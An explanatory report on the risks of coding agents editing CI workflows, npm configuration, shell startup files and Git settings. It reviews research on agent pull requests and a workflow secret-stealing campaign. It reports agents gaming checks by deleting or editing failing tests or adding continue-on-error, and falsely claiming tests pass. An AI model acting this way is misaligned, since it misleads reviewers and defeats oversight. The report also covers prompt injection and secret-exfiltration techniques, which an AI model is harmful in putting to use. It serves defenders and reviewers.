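# Agent changes to sensitive files outside production code: CI workflows, environment files, package manager configuration, shell startup files and credential helpers

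## How files outside production code come to run, and with what access

A coding agent is an AI system that reads a repository, edits files and runs commands to complete a task described in words. A repository is the folder that holds a software project and its change history. Much of what agents edit is production code, the code that reaches users. But a repository also holds files that users never receive, such as instructions for test machines, the list of packages to install and editor settings. A developer's home directory holds more of them. Many of these are sensitive files, which are files outside production code that another tool runs or follows, often with more access than whoever edited them has. Edits to these files tend to be short, such as a new version number or one extra line of settings, and are usually the routine maintenance they appear to be.

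Any JavaScript team might ask an agent to "make the tests run on the new Node version", and the agent could edit nine files that don't ship to users while doing exactly what the team asked. Node is the program that runs JavaScript outside a browser. The test machines install the version named in the project's CI workflow, so that number has to change. The agent may also need to edit `package.json`, which lists the project's packages and holds its test command. `.npmrc`, which holds settings for npm, the package manager that comes with Node, may contain an old option that no longer works. A `.env` or `.envrc` file may set a value that the new version rejects. If the developer's terminal still starts the old Node, the cause is probably a line in `.bashrc`, which the Bash shell runs when a terminal opens. The path to the old program may also appear in the editor's settings or in a Git hook,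 a script that Git runs before or after actions such as a commit. If a package lives in a private Git repository, npm may need a line in `.gitconfig` before it can download the package.

### Four questions to ask of a file

Because a reviewer can tell little from a file's name about what a change can do, it is more useful to ask which tool reads the file, when, under whose account, and what that account can access. The account is the identity under which a program runs, and it determines which files the program may open and which services will accept it.

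In continuous integration (CI), a service automatically builds and tests each change to the code. A CI workflow is a file that specifies the commands the service runs and the permissions and secrets they run with. A secret is a password, token or key that a tool uses to prove its authority. The workflow runs on a machine called the runner. On the code-hosting service GitHub, a runner can clone the repository, install testing software and then run commands that evaluate the code. An event triggers the workflow, such as someone opening a pull request, which is a proposed set of changes that others can review before anyone merges it into the main code.

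| File | Which tool reads it | When | Whose account | What the account can reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CI workflow | The CI service | On a push, a pull request or another event | The runner's, with a token for the repository | The repository and any secret the workflow names |
| `.env` | The application, or a library inside it | When the program starts | Whoever starts the program | The databases and services that the program uses |
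| `.envrc` | direnv, an add-on for the shell | On entering the folder, once the user has allowed the file | The developer's | Whatever the developer's terminal can reach |
| `package.json` | npm | On install, test, build or publish | Whoever runs npm, on a laptop or a runner | That machine's files, tokens and network |
| `.npmrc` | npm | On every npm command | Whoever runs npm | Package registries, with the tokens for them |
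| `.bashrc` | Bash | On opening a terminal | The developer's | The home directory, keys and cloud logins |
| `.gitconfig` | Git | On every Git command | The developer's | Every repository the developer can fetch from or push to |
| Git hook | Git | On commit, push and other Git actions | The developer's | Whatever the developer's terminal can reach |
| Editor settings | The editor | On opening a project that the user trusts | The developer's | Whatever the editor can reach |

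According to npm's *scripts*, npm runs the `prepare` command in `package.json` before it packs a project for publication, and also on a plain `npm install` in the project's folder. npm passes the line to the system's shell, so it can be any command. A developer who fetches a colleague's branch and installs its packages therefore also runs whatever `prepare` contains. Commands that a package manager runs before, during or after an installation are called lifecycle scripts. GitHub's *npm install-time security and GAT bypass2fa deprecation* (2026) announced that from version 12 npm no longer runs the lifecycle scripts of a project's dependencies, meaning the outside packages it installs, unless the project allows them. The new default does not affect the project's own scripts, which are the ones an agent edits while working.

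GitHub's *Secrets* states that a CI workflow can read a secret only if the workflow file explicitly includes it. This limits people who cannot edit the file, but anyone who can edit it can choose which secrets the workflow reads. GitHub therefore warns in its security guidance that any user with write access to a repository can read all the secrets it holds, although a team can require a reviewer's approval for access to some of them. An agent that pushes changes with its user's write access can read the same secrets as the user. Mohler (2024) writes in *Securing GitHub Actions Workflows* that CI tools "at their core offer remote code execution as a service". Remote code execution means running one's own commands on someone else's machine, which defenders normally try to prevent.

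### What an edit can do

An edit to a sensitive file can run a command, redirect a tool to another server or program, or weaken a check.

The most obvious effect of a change to these files is to run a command. An agent can do this by adding a step to a workflow, a command to the `test` line of `package.json`, or a line to `.bashrc`. A reviewer can at least read the command and ask why the agent's task, such as a Node upgrade, needs it.

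A redirect changes where a command gets its software without changing the command itself. According to npm's documentation, a single line in `.npmrc` can set the registry, the server from which npm downloads packages, for a whole family of packages. After such an edit, `npm install` looks the same but fetches those packages from a different server. According to the manual that Debian carries, each token in `.npmrc` belongs to a stated registry address, so that npm does not send credentials to the wrong host. Changing the registry therefore does not by itself give the old registry's token to the new one, and the concern is instead the software that the new registry supplies.

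Redirects can also swap one program for another. GitHub's *Upcoming breaking changes for npm v12* (2026) describes how a package that npm fetched from a Git repository could include its own `.npmrc`, which could replace the Git program that npm calls. This worked even when the user had told npm not to run scripts. Because the replacement was made through a setting, searching the `.npmrc` for commands would not have revealed it. Version 12 prevents this by refusing packages from Git repositories unless the user allows them.

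Weakening a check may have no visible effect on the day of the edit. In npm, the `allowScripts` field in `package.json` records which dependencies may run install scripts. The command that fills in the field normally approves one exact version of a package, the one someone has looked at. With a different option, it approves the package name alone, so every future version may run its scripts too. The two entries differ by a few characters, and the difference matters only if a bad version appears. Removing a test from the test command, or setting a workflow to continue after a failed step, may also have no immediate visible effect.

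### Why "not production code" is a poor measure of risk

The harm an edit to a file can do depends on what the tool that reads the file can access, which has little to do with whether the file ends up in production.

Suppose a company has a repository that contains only browser tests for its web shop. The tests need a trial copy of the shop, so somebody has stored a deployment token as a secret. If the token was chosen carelessly, it may also give access to the real shop. The test team may not have chosen it themselves, because GitHub lets an organization share one secret between many repositories to avoid creating duplicates. A policy can limit which repositories receive the secret. Without a tight policy, a token that one team made for its main product may be available to the workflows of a repository that nobody reviews very carefully.

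GitHub notes that it can also schedule workflows from several repositories onto the same machine when an organization shares a self-hosted runner. It advises administrators to check whether the machine holds private keys or access tokens, and whether it can reach sensitive services over the network. If so, a workflow edit in a minor repository can put the organization's most important repository at risk.

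Code that runs on a developer's laptop may also have access to sensitive credentials. Apache Magpie's *Secure agent setup* starts the agent through a wrapper that removes the cloud, GitHub and AI-service tokens it would otherwise inherit from the developer's shell, which suggests that ordinary shells often contain such tokens. *RIP post/preinstall scripts*, from Semgrep, a company that sells security tools, reports that install scripts run with the full privileges of whoever typed `npm install`, and that both developers' machines and CI systems hold cloud credentials and deployment tokens. Commands in a developer's `.bashrc` also run with that developer's privileges, so they can deploy to production if the developer can do so from the laptop without a further check.

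When an agent tidies up a shell startup file, the change can reach machines other than the developer's laptop, because many developers keep their personal settings in a repository and copy it to every computer they use. Teaching slides from UT Austin recommend this practice and show one set of files serving a laptop, a remote server and a shared laboratory machine on which the user has no administrator rights.

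The measure can also overstate risk. A workflow that references no secrets, has read-only access to the repository and runs on a fresh virtual machine can do little damage. Reviewers who treat every workflow edit as an emergency will soon stop reading those edits.

### Where bad edits come from

Some bad edits are mistakes. Microsoft's guide for its Visual Studio Code editor, *Understand trust and safety for AI agents*, warns that a model can produce code that looks correct but has bugs or relies on outdated interfaces. In a sensitive file, even a small error can do serious damage. An agent that cannot see why the tests fail on the runner might add a line to the workflow that prints every environment value, which is a normal way to debug. GitHub redacts secrets in the logs but says this is not guaranteed, because it relies largely on finding an exact match. A secret that has been re-encoded,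 or that sits inside a larger block of data, can therefore appear in the log in readable form. Some of the extra prompts that agents show are also meant to prevent mistakes. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* explains that Claude Code guards files such as `.gitconfig`, `.bashrc` and `.npmrc` to prevent accidental corruption.

Other bad edits begin with prompt injection, which is text planted in material an agent reads to make it follow someone else's instructions. An agent on the Node task will read upgrade notes, error messages, bug reports and documentation for unfamiliar packages, and a stranger may have written any of them. GitHub's *Safe Outputs (Pull Requests)*, which covers agents that run inside GitHub's own automation, lists prompt injection and inadvertent change as ways an agent might alter dependency lists, CI pipelines or the files that steer agents. By default, the system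 it describes refuses agents' changes to a long list of protected files. The list includes ordinary documentation such as `README.md` because agents often read it as context, and a file becomes close to sensitive once a tool acts on its contents.

An agent may also take a shortcut its user would not accept. This would probably fall under "misunderstood intent" in Visual Studio Code's guidance, which covers an agent choosing an unwanted approach or going beyond what the user meant. The term is a little generous, because an agent can meet the literal request for passing tests by deleting the one test that fails on the new Node version. Similarly, if a package needs an install script to work and npm 12 skips it, the tests fail, and the quickest fix is to approve the scripts of every package at once. The tests then pass, and the agent's report is accurate but incomplete. Visual Studio Code's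 guidance says that an agent's statement that it has finished does not prove that the result meets the user's requirements.

Mistakes, injections and shortcuts can all produce the same line in the same file, so a reviewer often cannot tell the cause from the edit, but the cause still affects which defence to choose. A test or a second reader has a good chance of finding a mistake, because nobody has tried to hide it. An attacker who uses an injection chooses the file and the effect and wants the edit to look unremarkable, so it makes sense to limit what the agent can touch and where it can send data. An agent takes shortcuts to reach the goal the user set, and a clearer request will prevent some of them. But instructions "aren't enforcement", as Visual Studio Code's guidance puts it, so a rule that matters needs a control outside the agent.

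### The delay between the edit and its effect

When an agent asks to run a command, its user can judge the command and see the result seconds later. If the agent edits a sensitive file instead, the user approves a change to text that takes effect when a tool next reads the file, and by then a different person may be at the keyboard.

A change to one of these files may take effect almost at once or months later. Some terminals run Git every time they draw a new prompt, so a change to Git's settings can take effect within moments. A line added to `.bashrc` runs when the next terminal opens, and a Git hook runs at the next commit or push. npm runs a `prepublishOnly` script only when somebody publishes the package. An agent could add such a script in March while a developer watches, and it would first run in May on the machine of a release manager who never saw the change, with that manager's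 right to publish.

Pull requests close part of this gap. GitHub's *About pull requests* describes a page that shows the diff, the lines a change adds and removes, alongside the discussion and the results of automated checks. Reviewers can comment on single lines, and a team can require approval before the merge. But reviewers see only changes to files that Git tracks. Workflows, `package.json` and the project's `.npmrc` normally appear in a diff. Many teams keep `.env` out of Git because it contains passwords. `.bashrc`, `.gitconfig` and the second, personal `.npmrc` that npm also reads are in the home directory, outside the project. Git hooks are inside the project's folder, but Docker's *Isolation layers*, a guide to running agents in isolation, points out that changes in `.git/hooks/` do not appear in the output of `git diff` and that users have to check them separately.

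A change can also take effect before it is merged, because a workflow may start as soon as the pull request opens, before anyone reviews it. On a self-hosted runner, that can be enough to compromise the machine. GitHub accounts for this in its own agent system, where pull requests from agents do not trigger CI by default.

A sandbox is a set of limits that the operating system enforces on what a program can read, write or reach over the network. In Visual Studio Code, approval determines whether an action can run without asking for confirmation, and the sandbox determines which resources a process can access once it runs. If a sandboxed agent tries to send a file to an unknown server, the operating system can refuse, whatever the agent's reasons. But the limits apply to the agent's processes, and a file the agent edited can remain after those processes end. In Docker's sandboxes, the agent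 works inside a small virtual machine. When the user shares a project folder directly with that machine, each edit appears on the user's own computer as soon as the agent writes it. When the user then commits, builds or opens the project outside the sandbox, the edited file runs with full access. *Sandboxing*, a documentation page for the code editor Zed, warns of the same risk with Zed's language servers, built-in Git client and regular terminal, which its agent sandbox doesn't cover.

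Docker offers a mode that gives the agent a private copy of the repository, so no edit reaches the user's computer until the user fetches it. This restores the chance to review edits before they arrive. It does not keep files confidential, because the agent can still read everything in the original folder, including an `.env` file that Git does not track. No form of isolation determines whether an edit is safe, and the University of Cambridge tells its developers that a sandbox does not replace reviewing an agent's changes before merging them.

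Restoring a file does not reverse commands that have already run, and how much they leave behind depends on the machine. GitHub's hosted runners are temporary virtual machines, so nothing that a bad workflow installs there survives. Installed software may remain on a self-hosted runner and certainly can on a laptop. A token copied off either machine keeps working until it expires or somebody revokes it.

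## CI workflow files: what a study of 33,596 agent pull requests found

CI workflows are the easiest of these files to study in large numbers because Git tracks them. On a public project, anyone can look up which agent changed a workflow, whether a maintainer merged the change and whether the build passed. *When AI Agents Touch CI/CD Configurations* (Ghaleb, 2026) examines these records for five coding agents: OpenAI Codex, GitHub Copilot, Devin, Cursor and Claude Code. Its main findings are that agents rarely edit CI files and that builds pass about as often when they do as when they don't. The pass rate is good evidence that the edits usually run, but it doesn't show that they are safe.

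### How Ghaleb identified CI changes

The data come from AIDev-pop, a public collection of 33,596 pull requests that the five agents opened in GitHub projects with more than 100 stars, a rough measure of popularity. Ghaleb used the October 2025 version, so every pull request is more than a year old, and the agents have changed a lot since.

Most CI services are configured in YAML, a text format for settings, but so are many other tools. Ghaleb therefore picked out YAML files by their extension and compared their names with patterns for 24 CI services. For example, GitHub Actions workflows go in the folder `.github/workflows/`. A manual check of a random sample found almost no false matches. The method misses some changes that affect the build, such as an edit to the test command in `package.json`.

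Of 711,923 file changes, 23,161 (3.25%) were to YAML files, and 7,817 of those (about 1.1% of all changes) were to CI files. The paper's abstract gives 3.25% as the share for CI files, but the body shows that this figure covers all YAML files. GitHub Actions accounted for 96.77% of the CI file changes, so the results are mostly about that one service.

Ten projects accounted for a third of all the YAML changes, while 47% of the projects with any YAML changes received them in a single pull request.

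### Merge rates and passing builds

For a team planning its reviews, the number of pull requests matters more than the number of files. Of 33,580 pull requests with a known outcome, 2,383 (7.1%) changed CI. A team that receives 100 agent pull requests a week can expect about seven to change CI and, at the merge rate Ghaleb found, would merge about five of them. Over a year, that is roughly 370 proposed changes and 250 merged ones. A team that uses agents to maintain its build system can expect more.

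Maintainers merged 1,615 of the 2,383 pull requests with CI changes (67.77%) and 22,399 of the 31,197 without (71.80%). Ghaleb also collected the results of 99,930 completed workflow runs. The runs succeeded 75.59% of the time when the pull request changed a GitHub Actions file and 74.87% of the time when it did not, a difference that could be due to chance.

| Agent | Merged, with CI changes | Merged, without | Runs passed, with CI changes | Runs passed, without |
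|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | 77.01% | 82.89% | 64.00% | 64.12% |
| Devin | 63.37% | 52.52% | 83.16% | 81.26% |
| Claude Code | 61.02% | 58.90% | 78.44% | 72.36% |
| Cursor | 60.00% | 65.74% | 83.13% | 79.10% |
| Copilot | 58.67% | 40.92% | 74.75% | 68.77% |
| All five | 67.77% | 71.80% | 75.59% | 74.87% |

The lower overall merge rate for CI changes is weak evidence that maintainers are stricter about them, because three of the five agents had higher merge rates with CI changes than without. Codex probably accounts for much of the overall gap. It opened most of the pull requests in the collection, had the highest merge rate and edited YAML least often, so it raises the average merge rate for pull requests that don't change CI.

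Copilot has the largest difference between pull requests with and without CI changes. The abstract and some later passages give this difference as 15.63 percentage points in favor of those with CI changes, but the paper's table gives 58.67% against 40.92%, which is 17.75 points. Some of the significance tests are also inconsistent. For Codex, the paper reports a test statistic of 2.91 with a p-value below 0.0001, but that statistic implies a p-value of about 0.09. The counts are therefore safer to rely on than the reported differences and test results.

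Ghaleb suggests that Copilot may be better at configuration than at general coding. Another possible explanation is that maintainers give it narrower and clearer tasks when CI is involved, and the data cannot distinguish between the two.

The absolute merge rates also depend on which pull requests a study counts. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh, 2026) covers only closed pull requests in Python projects, and maintainers had merged 874 of Copilot's 1,259, or 69%. Ghaleb's total covers nearly the whole collection, including pull requests that were still open, which probably explains part of the gap.

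Build results vary even more. In *Reliability of AI Bots Footprints in GitHub Actions CI/CD Workflows*, Shah, Habib and colleagues (2026) used the same AIDev data but kept only runs that an agent's pull request triggered and that either succeeded or failed. They found success rates of 93% for Copilot and 94% for Codex, though the Codex figure comes from only 180 runs. Neither study gives a dependable ranking of the agents. Ghaleb's comparison of pull requests with and without CI changes is more useful because it counts both groups in the same way.

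### Why the edits look routine

About one in fourteen agent pull requests includes a CI change, and most of these changes are probably small. Soualhi and Suleiman (2026), in *Co-Modifying Application Code and Deployment Infrastructure*, examined agent pull requests that changed both application code and infrastructure (CI files, container settings, server templates and automation scripts). In the larger of their two datasets, 47% of these pull requests changed exactly one infrastructure file, and about three quarters of those single files were CI files. Ogenrwot and Businge (2026), in *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code*, compared 24,014 merged agent pull requests with 5,081 from people and found that the agents' changes were generally smaller and touched fewer files. *Specifying and Maintaining Agentic Workflows* (2026) cites earlier research in which human developers' workflow edits were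 also usually small and mostly concerned configuration.

The edits also tend to fit the task. When an agent upgrades Node, the reviewer expects the workflow to change and may not notice if the agent also alters the line below the version number. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues found that people use agents mostly for repetitive, well-structured tasks, where a reviewer has seen many similar changes before.

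Ghaleb found that three in four CI runs succeed after an agent changes a workflow file, the same rate as after any other change.

### When the change alters the build itself

A passing build normally means that the project's checks ran and found nothing wrong. This holds only if the checks are the same as before. Suppose a workflow contains this step:

```yaml
- name: Run tests
  run: npm test
```

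If a test fails, `npm test` ends with an error code, the runner marks the step as failed, and the whole job fails. The pull request page shows a red cross. Now suppose that three of the project's 400 tests fail on the new version of Node, and an agent adds one line:

```yaml
- name: Run tests
  run: npm test
  continue-on-error: true
```

The same three tests fail, and the log still records the failures, but the runner continues to the next step. If nothing else goes wrong, it reports the job as successful, the page shows a green tick, and the run would count as a success in Ghaleb's data.

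The added line is a normal feature of GitHub Actions. It lets a team, for example, run its tests on a version of Node that it does not support yet without blocking everyone else's work. A reviewer may well have approved the same line elsewhere in the project, and has to notice that this time it applies to the tests the team relies on.

On an ordinary pull request, GitHub runs the workflow with the proposed edits already in it, so an edit to a workflow is checked partly by the edited version. Soualhi and Suleiman call this a "circular verification failure" and argue that green checks then provide "zero independent assurance of build integrity". That is too strong as a general rule. If the agent changed only the version number, the tests still ran and could have failed, and any workflows the agent didn't edit still provide independent results. But a reviewer has to read the workflow's diff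 to find out which case applies.

Builds catch some faulty edits. *Specifying and Maintaining Agentic Workflows* also describes a separate study by Ghaleb in which generated CI files were valid YAML but broke the CI service's rules about what a workflow may contain. Such mistakes tend to show up quickly because the service cannot run the file as intended. Builds are much better at exposing edits that break a workflow than edits that make it less strict.

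### Whether CI edits need extra scrutiny

Ghaleb advises teams that "most CI/CD changes may not need extra scrutiny", but also recommends tools that check CI files automatically. The study's evidence is too narrow to support the claim about scrutiny. Somebody may have accepted a merged change without reading it closely, and a successful run shows only that the commands finished without an error that the workflow treats as a failure.

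Neither measure covers what the workflow is allowed to do. An agent could raise the repository token's permissions from read to write, or give a step access to a secret it doesn't need, and the build would still pass. An attacker could then use the workflow to steal that secret.

*GHAgentCI* (Ogenrwot, Delgado Cervantes and colleagues, 2026) reports some of these security settings for a different group of files, workflows that start or configure a coding agent, for instance to review a pull request. A search of almost 197,000 active repositories found 9,265 such workflows in current use. Of those that a new issue or comment can trigger, 85% restricted who may trigger them, but only 19% explicitly stated the token's permissions, which is a basic safeguard. The rest get the repository's or organization's default permissions, which may allow more than the job needs. The figures do not show who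 wrote these workflows or whether the defaults were unsafe.

Developers merge some agent pull requests without any automated checks, not even a build. *Are We All Using Agents the Same Way?* (2026) examined agent pull requests merged by the same developer who had assigned the task. No automated check had run on 11.2% of the 1,018 pull requests merged by core developers, or on 19.1% of the 5,319 merged by occasional contributors.

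A reviewer has to read a workflow change to know whether it is only a one-digit version change, which does not need a long review. Only seven in a hundred pull requests change workflow files, so reading the workflow part of each diff takes little time.

### When application code and infrastructure change together

Soualhi and Suleiman's October 2026 study comes closer to measuring how maintainers treat these changes. It covers 26,999 merged pull requests created in June and July 2025. They come from a later version of AIDev and from a second dataset, MOSAIC-3M, which also contains pull requests by people. In both datasets, about 4.5% of the agents' pull requests combined application code with infrastructure.

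Combined pull requests are usually larger than those that change only application code, and larger pull requests take longer to merge anyway. To account for this, Soualhi and Suleiman tried to match each combined pull request with one that changed only application code. The two had to come from the same agent, concern the same kind of folder, belong to projects in the same family of programming languages, and change a similar number of application files. Either both or neither had to change tests. This produced 687 pairs in AIDev and 80 in MOSAIC-3M.

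In AIDev, the combined pull requests took a median of 16.60 hours to merge, compared with 3.47 hours for the application-only pull requests they were paired with. After also adjusting for the number of lines changed and the project's popularity, the total time was an estimated 3.24 times that of an application-only change. The multiple was 3.83 for CI files and 2.73 for templates that set up servers. Container settings and automation scripts made no statistically significant difference.

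The delay varied widely between pairs. Soualhi and Suleiman found a median difference within pairs of 0.84 hours, so in half of the pairs the combined pull request took at most about 50 minutes longer to merge than its partner, or merged sooner. The 13-hour figure reflects a group that took much longer to merge. In MOSAIC-3M, the combined pull requests merged slightly sooner than their partners, but 80 pairs are too few to rule out a delay.

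#### Did the infrastructure change cause the delay?

Soualhi and Suleiman present the delay as a causal effect. The matching gives this some support, because a slower agent or a larger number of application files cannot explain the gap. But they acknowledge that they could not observe the purpose of each change, so they could not match on it. A feature that needs a new build step may be harder to review than one that doesn't.

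The two pull requests in a pair also did not have to come from the same project. If agents edit CI files mostly in projects that merge everything slowly, the gap would appear even if the edits had no effect. *Testing with Coding Agents* (Milanese, Salzano and colleagues, 2026) shows how much differences between projects can matter. Across all 391 Java projects in that study, pull requests with and without agent involvement changed test code about equally often, at 60.1% and 59.4%. Within the same project, and for changes of the same size, the odds of changing test code were 1.65 times higher with agent involvement. The overall rates were similar because agents did more of their work in projects that tested less.

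The matching also discarded 292 of the 979 combined pull requests in AIDev because their sizes were too unusual to pair, and the study excludes pull requests that maintainers rejected. Adding infrastructure to a change plausibly slows it down, but how much is uncertain, especially since the effect did not appear in the second dataset.

#### More careful review or more work?

Time to merge runs from opening a pull request to merging it, so it includes reading, waiting for a reviewer, rerunning a failed build and fixing the errors. In AIDev, 53.1% of the combined pull requests had a formal review, compared with 47.5% of their partners, and the combined ones also received slightly more comments.

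Combined pull requests with CI files had the longest delays but not the most discussion. In AIDev, they went through an average of 2.22 rounds of outside review, compared with 3.11 for those with automation scripts. In MOSAIC-3M, the averages were 0.88 and 3.42. If maintainers had spent the extra hours examining CI files, those pull requests would probably have gone through the most rounds of review. Much of the delay was probably waiting and repair work, although the data don't show how long maintainers spent reading without commenting.

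Maintainers merged 43.1% of agents' combined pull requests in AIDev and 56.2% in MOSAIC-3M without a comment or review from anyone but the author, typically in about half an hour. Soualhi and Suleiman describe these changes as uninspected, but the data do not quite establish that, since a developer can read a diff and merge it without writing anything. The gap in formal reviews is more informative. In MOSAIC-3M, 73.4% of people's combined pull requests had a formal review, compared with 36.2% of agents'. Trusted insiders merging their own work does not seem to be the only reason. Among contributors without write access, 82.7% of all pull requests by people received an outside review, compared with 63.6% of those by agents.

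Agent pull requests that changed only the application's settings and infrastructure, such as a `package.json` in the application's folder and a workflow file, merged fastest, with a median time of 1.13 hours. These were the most routine-looking changes, similar to a Node upgrade.

### Descriptions that do not match the change

A reviewer with little time may rely on the pull request's description, which the agent usually writes. Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, tested how well descriptions matched the changes in 23,247 closed pull requests from AIDev. They scored each pull request on whether the description's length suited the amount of code changed, whether the kinds of file it mentioned had changed, and whether its wording suited the type of task.

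By this score, 406 descriptions (1.7%) were badly mismatched. The rate was highest for chores (general project upkeep), at 4.0%, or 24 of 600. Two annotators sorted 432 partly or wholly mismatched descriptions by type. The most common problem, at 45.4%, was describing changes the agent had not made. In 22.0%, the description left out significant changes, which matters more for sensitive files because the reviewer is not told to look for them.

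Reviewers seem to notice many of the mismatches. They accepted 28.3% of the badly mismatched pull requests and 80.0% of the others, and the mismatched ones they accepted took an average of 55.8 hours to merge, compared with 16.0 hours for the others. However, it is fairly easy to notice when a description claims work that is missing from the diff, so these results may not apply when a description leaves out something small.

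The true rate of mismatches is uncertain. In 600 pull requests that annotators judged, the score flagged 55% of the real mismatches, and 74% of its flags were correct. It is also poorly suited to finding an unmentioned workflow edit. If an agent describes its code and test changes accurately but leaves out a one-line edit to a CI file, the file types in the description have all changed and its length still looks right. The sample covers six types of task, none of which is CI work.

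People write incomplete descriptions too. Ogenrwot and Businge measured how closely descriptions resembled the code changes and found that agents did as well as people or slightly better. One of their measures, which uses a language model to compare meaning, averaged 0.936 for agents and 0.929 for people. With nearly every description scoring that high, the measure is unlikely to reveal one missing line.

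Agents also misreport test results. *AgentLens* (2026), an evaluation of coding agents' work, found overstated or unverifiable claims of checking in 13 of 32 reviews, and some agents reported clean checks after explicit failures. *Are We All Using Agents the Same Way?* describes a contributor who asked Copilot to move a set of interface tests to a new system. When the build failed, Copilot pushed another change and replied that "all tests are now passing", but the build failed again. The tests passed after several more attempts, and the developer accepted the pull request with two other checks still failing.

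### Agents that weaken checks to get a pass

An agent can get a pass by deleting a failing test. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) lists other ways: loosening what a test requires, marking a test to be skipped, changing the expected output to match what the code now produces, or altering the system that runs the tests. CI workflows are part of that system.

Researchers test for this behavior with tasks that an agent cannot complete honestly. In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026), the agent receives a written specification and five tests, one of which contradicts the specification. The agent must follow the specification and not edit the test file. A correct solution fails one test, so an agent that passes all five has either edited the tests or written code that treats the contradictory one as a special case. ImpossibleBench does the same with two established sets of coding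 tasks. According to *Truthgate* (2026), it showed that leading models often pass the impossible versions, sometimes by modifying the tests.

The results depend heavily on the task. *EvilGenie* (2025) tested three commercial coding agents on 145 clearly specified programming problems, and none edited the test file. All three cheated in other ways on some problems, and did so far more often when the instructions were ambiguous. A request only to "fix the build" is similarly ambiguous, because it does not rule out changing the build.

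Newer models have not always cheated less. *EvilGenie* found that cheating declined over time among Anthropic's reasoning models. But *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026), which checked successful results on five sets of agent tasks, found that confirmed cheating generally rose from one model release to the next until OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Fable 5.1 came out.

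Milanese and colleagues studied 114,134 pull requests that Java projects merged between January 2025 and April 2026, of which 18,375 showed signs of agent involvement. Among changes of the same size in the same project, pull requests with signs of agent involvement added tests more often than the others and modified or deleted tests less often.

Milanese and colleagues also looked for tests that had lost every check in their own code, so that they could fail only if the program crashed. They found 458 among the test methods modified with an agent's involvement (0.79%) and 1,658 among those modified without (0.49%). The cases clustered in a few projects, and in a typical project the agents' rate was lower than the developers'. Some of the missing checks may have been moved to a shared helper. The researchers conclude that they cannot tell from the data whether agents weaken tests more often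 than developers do. Their method would also miss checks that were loosened but not removed.

A mock replaces a real component, such as a database, during a test. Mocks can make a test less useful without removing any checks, because the test can pass even when the real component would fail. *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* (2026) found that agents added mocks in 36% of the commits in which they changed tests, compared with 26% for other authors. Milanese and colleagues detected no such difference in the tests that agents added to Java projects, so the pattern may depend on the language or the project.

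The Java study includes only merged changes, so it cannot show how often agents propose to weaken a test and a reviewer stops them. It also counts only changes to test code, so it would miss an agent that adds `continue-on-error` to a workflow without changing any tests.

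## CI workflow files: the secret-stealing campaign of October and November 2026

In November 2026, an attacker pushed changes to thousands of GitHub repositories to make their workflows send the projects' secrets to an outsider. A workflow changed this way can still run every test correctly. Investigators call the campaign wfx-loot, and it followed several similar ones in September and October. The reports attribute all of them to people using stolen accounts, not to coding agents. They are still relevant to agents because an agent working with its user's token has the same access as a thief who has stolen it.

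### Where a workflow gets its access

This workflow runs a project's tests:

```yaml
on: push
permissions:
  contents: read
jobs:
  test:
    runs-on: ubuntu-latest
    steps:
      - uses: actions/checkout@v7
      - run: ./scripts/test.sh
        env:
          SHOP_TOKEN: ${{ secrets.SHOP_TOKEN }}
```

The first line names the event that starts the workflow, here a push to any branch. GitHub normally uses the version of the workflow file in the commit that triggered the run (GitHub, 2026, *Control who and what triggers GitHub Actions workflows*). By default, anyone with write access to the repository can therefore run an edited workflow immediately by pushing it to a branch.

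The event also affects what the workflow can access. According to GitHub's *Compromised runners*, an ordinary pull request from a fork (someone else's copy of the repository) gets read-only permissions and no secrets. A push, or a pull request from a branch inside the repository, may get secrets and write access. The `pull_request_target` event gives a workflow the main repository's token and secrets even when the pull request comes from a fork. If the workflow downloads and runs the outsider's code, that code has the same access. In *Safer pull_request_target defaults for GitHub Actions checkout*, GitHub (2026) blames this mistake for several supply-chain incidents. Since June 2026, the newest version of GitHub's checkout action, which downloads the code, has blocked the most common forms of this mistake.

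The `permissions` lines limit the token that GitHub creates for each job. The token has only the listed permissions and expires when the job ends (GitHub, 2021). The job above can read the repository's files but can't change them unless someone edits the list.

These limits apply only to the token, not to secrets. The last line of the example passes one secret to the test script, but a workflow can request all of a repository's secrets in a single expression. In one of the October campaigns, called Gheist, the attacker's workflow gave its token no permissions and still requested every secret. A reviewer who sees an empty permissions list still has to check which secrets the file requests.

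The `uses` line runs an action, a ready-made step that the workflow fetches from another repository. GitHub maintains `actions/checkout`, but many popular actions come from third parties. GitHub warns that a single compromised action would have access to all the secrets configured on the repository and might be able to write to it. This has happened to widely used actions, including tj-actions/changed-files and trivy-action, which GitHub (2026) lists among the targets of attacks in the year to March 2026. The version label after the `@` can later point to different code, so Mohler recommends naming an exact commit instead.

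### Scripts that a workflow calls

The `run` line in the example calls `scripts/test.sh`, an ordinary file in the repository. If someone edits that script, the next run executes the new commands on the same runner with access to `SHOP_TOKEN`, even though the workflow file hasn't changed. The same is true of any script that `test.sh` calls, and of the test command in `package.json` if a workflow runs `npm test`.

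A script that a workflow calls can search the runner for secrets already there, but it can't request more from GitHub as a workflow file can. The wfx-loot script searched the runner's memory and the files where cloud tools keep their credentials. Bailey (2026), in *wfx-loot*, therefore advises victims to replace every secret the workflow could reach, not only the ones it names.

StepSecurity's *WFX Phantom* reports that the attacker pasted the stealer into shell scripts that CI already ran, such as `update.sh` and `tests/retry_env.sh`. A reviewer who checked only `.github/workflows/` would have missed those edits. To find which files need the same care as a workflow, a team can follow the calls from each `run` line.

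### How wfx-loot worked

Bailey reports that the campaign began at around 12:45 UTC on November 10. The attacker already had valid tokens for real developer and bot accounts and did not need to exploit a bug in GitHub. StepSecurity could not establish how the attacker got them. It traced 173 of the pull requests, from 19 accounts, to tokens that GitHub had issued to an app from the hosting company Fly.io, but found no evidence of a breach at Fly.io. GitHub still showed the account's owner as the author of each of those pull requests.

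In each repository that a token could write to, the attacker first opened a harmless pull request, titled "docs: dependency audit notes", just to confirm write access.

If the token's permissions and the repository's setup allowed it, the attacker then pushed a shell script of about 1,500 lines. Commits titled "ci: refresh build cache" added the script to an existing workflow. Commits titled "chore: add ci helper" put it in a hidden file and added an npm lifecycle script to run it, so it would also run on the computer of any developer who installed the project's packages. The attacker also created new workflows on temporary branches.

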